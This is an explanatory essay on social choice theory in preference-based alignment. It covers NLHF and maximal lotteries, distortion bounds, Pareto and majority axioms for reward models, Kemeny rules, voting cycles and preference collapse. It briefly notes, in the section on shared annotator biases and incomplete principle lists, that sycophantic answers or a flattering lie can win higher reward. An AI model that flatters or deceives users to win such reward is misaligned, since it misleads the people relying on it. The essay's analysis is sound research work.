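Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) applies the same idea to language models. The developer first trains a preference model to predict the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers one response to a prompt over another. The developer then trains the language model against opponents drawn from its earlier versions, favouring answers that are likely to be preferred to theirs. How well an answer does therefore depends on the opponent's strategy. If the opponent mostly answers a, then c does well, but once c becomes common, b does better. Training aims for the equilibrium,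 where no change of strategy helps. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that this equilibrium is a maximal lottery when there is no penalty for departing from the original model.

Since NLHF never computes a single score for each response, it isn't limited to rankings that a linear reward can produce. In the seven-candidate example, it would always choose the compromise a*, which no linear reward can rank first. This assumes that the preference model predicts the vote shares correctly and that the language model can learn any distribution of responses.

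### How much average utility is lost

Neither axiom depends on how strongly people feel, and comparisons only partly reveal this. Suppose people choose b over a two thirds of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this could be because everyone gives b a utility lead of 0.69, or because half give b a lead of 6.9 while the other half prefer a by 0.69, for an average lead of 3.1. Procaccia and colleagues use such pairs of populations to prove that no method can always recover the average reward, even from unlimited comparisons.

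Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much average utility this can lose. In their model, each person's utility u for a response lies between 0 and 1, and the person picks a over b with probability σ(η(u(a) − u(b))), where η sets how strongly choices depend on utility. When η = 1, people pick a response with utility 1 over one with utility 0 73% of the time, and when η = 10 they almost always do. A method's distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case over populations.

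Suppose η = 10 and 69% of people get a utility of 0.1 from A and nothing from B. The other 31% get 1 from B and nothing from A. The first group is nearly indifferent and picks A only 73% of the time, but A still wins 50.4% of all comparisons, so PMC requires A to rank first. Without a constraint on training, both RLHF and NLHF would produce a model that always answers A, for an average utility of 0.069. Always answering B would give 0.31, 4.5 times as much.

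This is close to the worst that can happen with NLHF. Its distortion is at most

(η/2) · (e^η + 1)/(e^η − 1),

which is 1.08 for η = 1 and 5.00 for η = 10. Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee less when each person makes one comparison. Bradley–Terry reward learning does worse, with a distortion between about η and the order of η². So although maximising average utility can conflict with PMC, the method with the best guarantee follows the majority whenever one response beats all the others.

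A short proof of the upper bound appears in Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*. Take a person who gets utility u from one response and v from another. The expected margin of the first over the second is f(u − v), where f(d) = 2σ(ηd) − 1. For d between 0 and 1, the curve f lies below the line (η/2)d and above the line sd, where s = f(1) = (e^η − 1)/(e^η + 1). It follows that

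f(u − v) ≤ (η/2)u − sv

for all utilities between 0 and 1. Now draw the first response from the maximal lottery and the second from the lottery with the highest average utility, then average over people. The left side is at least zero, because a maximal lottery never loses on average. So s times the best average utility is at most η/2 times the maximal lottery's, which gives the bound.

The gap between the methods widens when training has to keep the system close to its original behaviour, as it usually does in practice. Gölz and colleagues compare each method with the best policy that stays equally close to that behaviour. NLHF's guarantee still holds, but RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with η. If developers don't draw the two responses in each pair independently, no function of η bounds RLHF's distortion.

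Real losses may be much smaller than these worst cases. Brodkey and colleagues simulated one comparison per person from people's ratings of four coffees and measured the results on held-out ratings. In the group that fared worst, NLHF had an average distortion of 1.28. The researchers' own method, which can give different answers to different groups, reduced this to 1.08.

### What a second comparison reveals

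Average utility is the same whether a response gives everyone a utility of 2 or gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. Some measures of welfare favour the more equal outcome. Nash welfare multiplies people's utilities together, or equivalently averages their logarithms. Risk-adjusted welfare subtracts α times the standard deviation of utilities from their average, where a larger α means more aversion to inequality. Both require information about how utilities vary across people.

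Ge and colleagues show in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* that one comparison per person can't provide this information, however many people the developer asks. Suppose the features are formality and length. In one population, half the people want formal answers, half want informal ones, and nobody cares about length. In another, half want long answers, half want short ones, and nobody cares about formality. Every comparison splits both populations evenly, so one comparison per person can't distinguish them. But a very formal answer of medium length divides the first population sharply and leaves the second indifferent.

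Two comparisons from the same person can separate the two populations. The developer first offers an answer that is more formal and longer than its rival, then one that is more formal but shorter. People in the first population care only about formality, so they accept both or reject both, while people in the second accept exactly one. Two comparisons per person are enough in general, so a developer only has to link two comparisons by the same annotator, not keep a full record of each annotator. Ge and colleagues prove that a single comparison also suffices if people can say whether their preference is strong.

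In this setting, one comparison per person is enough to find the response with the highest average utility. This is consistent with the result on distortion because Ge and colleagues add the assumption that every person's weight vector has length 1. That assumption fixes how strongly each person feels, so the directions of their preferences determine the average.

A developer who knows the distribution must still choose a measure of welfare, and some measures violate PO. Suppose one response gives everyone a utility of 1, and another gives half the people 2 and the other half 6. Everyone prefers the second. Its average utility is 4 and its standard deviation is 2, so with α = 2 its risk-adjusted welfare is 0, compared with 1 for the first. Nash welfare can't reverse a unanimous preference this way, because raising everyone's utility always raises the product.

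## Should a reward model have to respect unanimity and majorities?

Whether PO and PMC are good tests of a reward model depends partly on why annotators disagree. If some of them are making mistakes, there is a truth to estimate, and researchers can use statistics to judge how well a method estimates it, but if they want different things, someone has to decide how to combine their wishes.

### Estimating a truth or combining values

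Bradley–Terry fitting is well justified when disagreement is error around one correct score for each response. Ge and colleagues argue that this justification fails when people's values legitimately differ, because then no correct score exists. They think developers should instead ask which properties a method has, as Arrow did for elections. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, call the way RLHF combines diverse preferences opaque or flawed.

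Even without claiming that a correct score exists, a defender of Bradley–Terry can rightly say that the fit predicts the next annotator's choice as well as its form allows. But prediction doesn't settle what to reward. In the example with five voters and three colours, a developer who knows every vote share exactly must still decide whether red or blue gets the higher reward.

The statistical reading is much older than RLHF. Condorcet used it in the 1780s to justify majority voting, and H. Peyton Young set it out in modern terms in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting* (1988). Suppose there is one true ranking, and each voter independently judges each pair correctly with probability q, which is above 1/2. If a ranking agrees with A of the N votes, the probability of those votes, given that the ranking is true, is

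q^A · (1 − q)^(N − A).

This grows with A, so the most likely ranking is the Kemeny ranking, the one with the fewest disagreements. For the five voters it is blue, red, green, which agrees with 11 of the 15 votes, while red, blue, green agrees with 10.

So the statistical reading doesn't always count against the axioms. When every ranking is available, Kemeny satisfies both PO and PMC. Bradley–Terry gives a different answer because it assumes that people seldom misjudge a pair that is far apart in quality. The answer also depends on whether the developer wants the most probable ranking or the most probable best colour. If q is 0.55 and all six rankings were equally likely beforehand, the ranking blue, red, green is still the most probable, but red is more likely than blue to be the best colour, at 44% to 40%. Red also comes first in the Bradley–Terry fit.

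Estimation suits questions with a right answer, such as whether a piece of code works or a date is correct. Conitzer and colleagues cite research on "epistemic democracy", the use of voting to settle questions of fact, as a reason to expect a broader group to give more accurate feedback. Halpern and colleagues note that standard methods have done well on tasks where evaluators largely agree. Estimation is a poor fit for questions like whether abortion should be legal, but one reward model has to score answers to both kinds of question.

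### Is unanimity too rare to matter?

The usual objection to PO is that large groups almost never agree completely, and Hollender and Kraiczy accept that this is true of human raters. Halpern and colleagues' defence of PO as a minimum standard still holds, because a method that sometimes gets unanimous cases wrong is suspect on harder cases too. But this defence doesn't justify large sacrifices elsewhere to remove the last few violations.

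Pareto optimality applies far more often when the voters are written principles. Conitzer and colleagues compare treating principles as voters to the philosophy of science, where theories may rank differently on virtues such as simplicity and accuracy, and to decisions that weigh several criteria. If one response is more helpful, more honest and more harmless than another, it is hard to justify giving it the lower reward.

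How often all the principles agree depends on how many there are. If their verdicts were independent coin flips, three principles would agree on a quarter of all pairs and twenty on about one pair in 500,000. Real principles overlap and conflict, so these figures are only a rough guide, but unanimity becomes rare again when the list of principles is long.

The list of principles also has to be complete. Suppose it includes helpfulness and harmlessness but omits honesty. A flattering lie might beat a blunt truth on both, and PO would then require the lie to have the higher reward. Adding honesty to the list removes this requirement, because the lie no longer wins on every principle. When the voters are people, a consideration missing from the list can still affect the result through somebody's vote.

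There is also a practical obstacle to enforcing PO. In Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training on written principles, the developer shows a language model some of the principles and two responses, then records the probability that the model picks each response. As Conitzer and colleagues describe the procedure, a single verdict can combine several principles. To enforce PO, a developer has to ask for a separate verdict under each principle.

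### Can everyone be wrong?

Annotators share biases. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, mention preferences for long answers and for sycophantic ones. They suggest modeling each person's real utility as a weighted sum of a response's features, and their choices as following a distorted sum that gives some features too much weight. Suppose everyone gives accuracy a weight of 1 and length a weight of 0.1, but length counts five times as much as it should when they compare responses. If one response is 4 units longer than another and 1 unit less accurate, its real value is 0.6 lower, but it looks better by 1. Every annotator therefore picks it, and PO requires the reward model to rank it higher even though it is worse.

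Developers could try to correct such biases before combining the votes. Conitzer and colleagues are wary of this because a correction needs a model of what people "truly" value, which may not correspond to anything real. It might also discard useful information or let developers remove feedback they find inconvenient.

None of this justifies the reversals that linear fits produce. Those depend on the lengths and directions of the comparison vectors, not on whether the annotators were biased. A developer with evidence that people overvalue long responses should correct for it in the data or the features, where others can see and dispute the correction.

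A small panel can also be unanimous by chance. If each annotator is right 60% of the time, three who agree are right 77% of the time. When thousands of similar comparisons support the opposite ranking, a fitted model that contradicts the panel may well be closer to the truth. This is a good reason not to treat every unanimous panel as a constraint, at least on questions of fact. It doesn't apply to the counterexample by Ge and colleagues, where the whole population agrees and there is no sampling error.

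A harder case is agreement that rests on conflicting beliefs. Suppose one response recommends that a town charge drivers a toll to enter its centre, and another recommends against it. Half the annotators want less traffic and are 80% sure the toll will reduce it. The other half are shopkeepers who want more traffic and are 80% sure the toll will increase it by freeing up parking spaces. Everyone gains 1 if traffic changes as they wish, loses 1 if it changes the other way, and loses 0.1 to the toll in either case. Each person expects to gain 0.5, so all of them prefer the first response. But traffic can't both rise and fall, so whichever way it changes, half of them will gain 0.9 and the other half will lose 1.1, an average loss of 0.1.

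PO still requires the first response to rank higher, because the votes don't contain the reasons behind them. Conitzer and colleagues propose a design that would record some of those reasons. Respondents would justify their rankings by how well each response satisfies principles from a fixed menu, and the system would learn to rate responses on each principle and combine the ratings. Less traffic and more trade could then be separate principles, and the developer could check the forecasts against evidence from other towns. Using principles as voters largely avoids the problem, as long as each principle is applied only to its own subject and all are applied using the same facts.

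### Should 51% decide everything?

PMC gives a bare majority complete control whenever that majority shares a feasible ranking. Lederer, Peters and Wąs (2024), in *The Squared Kemeny Rule for Averaging Rankings*, object to this when a ranking combines several criteria. If a traveller sorts hotels with 60% weight on price, 30% on reviews and 10% on location, PMC requires the ranking by price alone and the Kemeny rule returns it, but the traveller does not want that ranking. They argue that a criterion with 51% of the weight should have 51% of the influence.

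Their alternative is squared Kemeny, a rule that John Kemeny proposed in 1959 alongside what is now called the Kemeny rule. It squares each voter's number of disagreements with the output before averaging, so one large disagreement counts for more than several small ones with the same total. This makes it behave like a mean, whereas the Kemeny rule behaves like a median.

With only two input rankings, the effect is easy to calculate. Suppose they differ on d pairs and the first has a share p of the weight. An output that differs from the first on k of those pairs, and from the second on the other d − k, has a cost of

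p·k² + (1 − p)·(d − k)².

This is lowest at k = (1 − p)d, rounded to a whole number. Lederer and colleagues took six hotels in New Haven whose rankings by price and by user score differ on ten pairs. With 70% of the weight on price, the output ranking matches the price ranking on seven of the ten.

The five voters also have just two rankings, which differ on two pairs. The larger group has 60% of the votes, so its share of the two pairs is 1.2, which rounds to one. Squared Kemeny therefore gives red, blue, green, the same ranking that made Bradley–Terry fitting fail PMC. Anyone who prefers averaging to majority rule would count this result in favour of Bradley–Terry fitting.

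A rule can violate PMC and still satisfy PO. Suppose every voter prefers a to b but the output ranks b above a. Swapping only these two gives a ranking that agrees with every voter on a and b. Checking the candidates between them shows that it also agrees with each voter on at least as many of the other pairs. The new ranking is closer to every voter, so the original can't have had the lowest squared cost. With a linear reward, the new ranking may be infeasible, in which case this proof fails, as it does for Kemeny.

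PMC is least convincing when the voters are read as principles, which is the reading that makes PO most convincing. If one response is slightly more helpful and slightly more honest than another but far more harmful, it wins by two principles to one, because PMC counts how many principles favor each response and ignores by how much. Developers could give harmlessness more than half the weight, but then the majority ranking would just be the ranking by harmlessness.

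Lederer and colleagues consider majority rule desirable in elections and in the search for a true ranking. It is also harder to manipulate. Conitzer and colleagues give the example of three evaluators who rate a response 3, 6 and 6 out of 10. If the first evaluator reports 0 instead of 3, the average falls from 5 to 4, closer to that evaluator's true rating, while the median stays at 6. Under Squared Kemeny, too, a voter can sometimes get a better result by misreporting. Dai and Fleisig consider strategic voting less pressing in RLHF because there are so many possible responses and the output is a score for each instead of one winner. That seems right for paid annotators, who have little to gain, but less so for an organised group that wants to influence what a widely used system outputs about the group.

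Some decisions may also call for a majority because they bind everybody. Dai and Fleisig cite the political theorist David Miller, who argued in 1992 that Borda often works well but that key normative decisions might demand majority rule. They distinguish preferences that a developer could personalise, such as how to explain a maths problem, from judgments that must apply to all users. On this view, PMC is a plausible rule for deciding whether a system may help with a dangerous request, but a poor one for choosing the system's tone.

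### The jump at one half

Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that PMC is desirable because it requires an abrupt change when a group's share passes 50%. Any rule that ranks two responses has to switch their order at some point, but PMC can force many pairs to switch at once. For the six hotels, all ten disputed pairs would switch when the weight on price crossed one half, whereas squared Kemeny switches one pair for every ten percentage points of weight.

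Abrupt changes make the result depend on who happens to be in the sample. Suppose 51% of the population share one ranking and the other 49% share another. In a random sample of 1,001 people, the smaller group would be the majority 26% of the time. Two developers who each drew such a sample and followed PMC would get opposite answers to every disputed question 39% of the time. If they averaged the two groups instead, their results would hardly differ.

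### When there is no majority ranking

PMC requires nothing when majorities form a cycle. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* shows that cycles become nearly certain as the number of responses grows. If at least three labellers each pick a ranking of n responses uniformly at random, the probability of at least one cycle is at least

1 − c₁ · e^(−c₂n),

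where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants.

A rough version of this bound is easy to derive for three labellers. If they rank responses at random, their majority preferences over any three given responses form a cycle with probability 1/18. Thirty responses contain ten separate groups of three, which are independent, so the probability of avoiding a cycle is at most (17/18)^10, or about 56%. For 300 responses, the bound is about 0.3%. The true probabilities are lower because this calculation ignores overlapping groups.

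This result depends mainly on the number of responses, not the number of labellers. Dong and colleagues mistakenly describe it as a result about a growing pool of labellers. With random rankings of three responses, the chance of a cycle rises only from 5.6% with three labellers to about 8.8% with a very large number.

Completely random rankings are unrealistic because they mean no response is better liked than any other. The paper therefore extends the theorem to the Luce model, in which each response has a weight. A labeller picks a first choice with probability proportional to the weights, then picks a second from the rest in the same way, and so on. Cycles still become nearly certain as the number of responses grows, provided the weights stay within fixed bounds, but the constants now depend on those bounds and on the number of labellers.

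If one response has twice the weight of another, two thirds of labellers prefer it on average, and a majority of 1,001 labellers will almost never prefer the other. For a fixed set of responses with clearly different weights, cycles therefore disappear as labellers are added. They return when there are so many responses that some have almost equal weights. In this model, a large panel's cycles mostly involve responses that people like about equally, so ranking those in the wrong order does little harm.

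Neither model covers a population split into two camps, each with a fixed ranking. In that case the larger camp's ranking is always the majority ranking, so no cycle can occur however many responses there are. How often PMC applies to real preference data is therefore an empirical question.

Pairwise majority consistency (PMC) doesn't constrain a rule when majority preferences contain a cycle, even if one response beats all the others. The same paper gives an example with four responses in which the fourth beats the others with 53%, 52% and 51% of the vote, while those three form a cycle among themselves. A rule could rank the fourth response last without violating PMC. A developer who wants to prevent this has to require Condorcet consistency as well.

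### How preference training differs from an election

An election has a fixed list of candidates, and voting theory usually assumes that every voter ranks all of them. Dai and Fleisig point out that in preference training, the possible responses are unlimited, each evaluator sees only a few, and the evaluators may not represent the people who will use the system. An election also ends with one or more winners, whereas a reward model has to score responses that nobody has voted on.

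They conclude that some axioms have no clear meaning in this setting and that others need new definitions. Their version of unanimity covers unseen responses and unseen voters. If everyone in the population has a reward for a that exceeds their reward for b by more than ε, the model's score for a must also exceed its score for b by more than ε. When ε is zero and rewards are linear, this is essentially the condition that Hollender and Kraiczy call PO over all directions. When ε is above zero, we can't tell from ordinary comparisons whether the condition applies, because someone who always picks the response they like better makes the same choices however large the difference is.

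Dai and Fleisig's version of Condorcet consistency departs further from the original. It requires a to score higher than b when the average of people's reward differences favours a, so it compares average utility instead of counting how many people prefer each option. They describe it as capturing the idea of majority preference, but the average and the majority can favour different options. If 51% of people prefer a by 1 and 49% prefer b by 3, the average favours b by 0.96, so the axiom requires b to score higher even though most people prefer a.

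Applying PO to a sample of voters instead of the whole population also changes what it requires. Any preference that the whole population shares will be unanimous in every sample, so a rule that respects unanimity in the sample also respects it in the population, at least for the responses in the data. But the rule must also follow preferences that are unanimous in the sample only by chance.

### From the reward to the system's behaviour

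Halpern and colleagues warn that a system trained on a reward with good properties may not share them, which matters because people use the system, not the reward model. Suppose everyone prefers a to b, so PO requires a higher reward for a, and the difference is 1. Before training, 10% of the system's answers were a and 90% were b. Ideal training with β = 1 raises a's share only to 23%, so the system still usually gives the answer that everyone likes less. With β = 3, a's share reaches 69%.

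Stronger training makes the system follow the order of the rewards more closely, but it also makes the system give the minority's answer less and less often, as in the 60/40 example. Halpern and colleagues call this preference collapse.

A reward can also violate PO with almost no effect on behaviour. In the six-candidate counterexample, the fitted rewards of the misranked pair were 0 for c and −0.018 for c′, far below the 0.53 for a. If all six responses were equally likely before training, then with β = 30 the system would give c about one eight-millionth as often as a, so ranking c′ below c would hardly matter. The same error is serious on a prompt where the system's only likely answers resemble c and c′. If those two were equally likely before training, the same training would reduce the share of c′ to 37%, although every voter prefers it to c.
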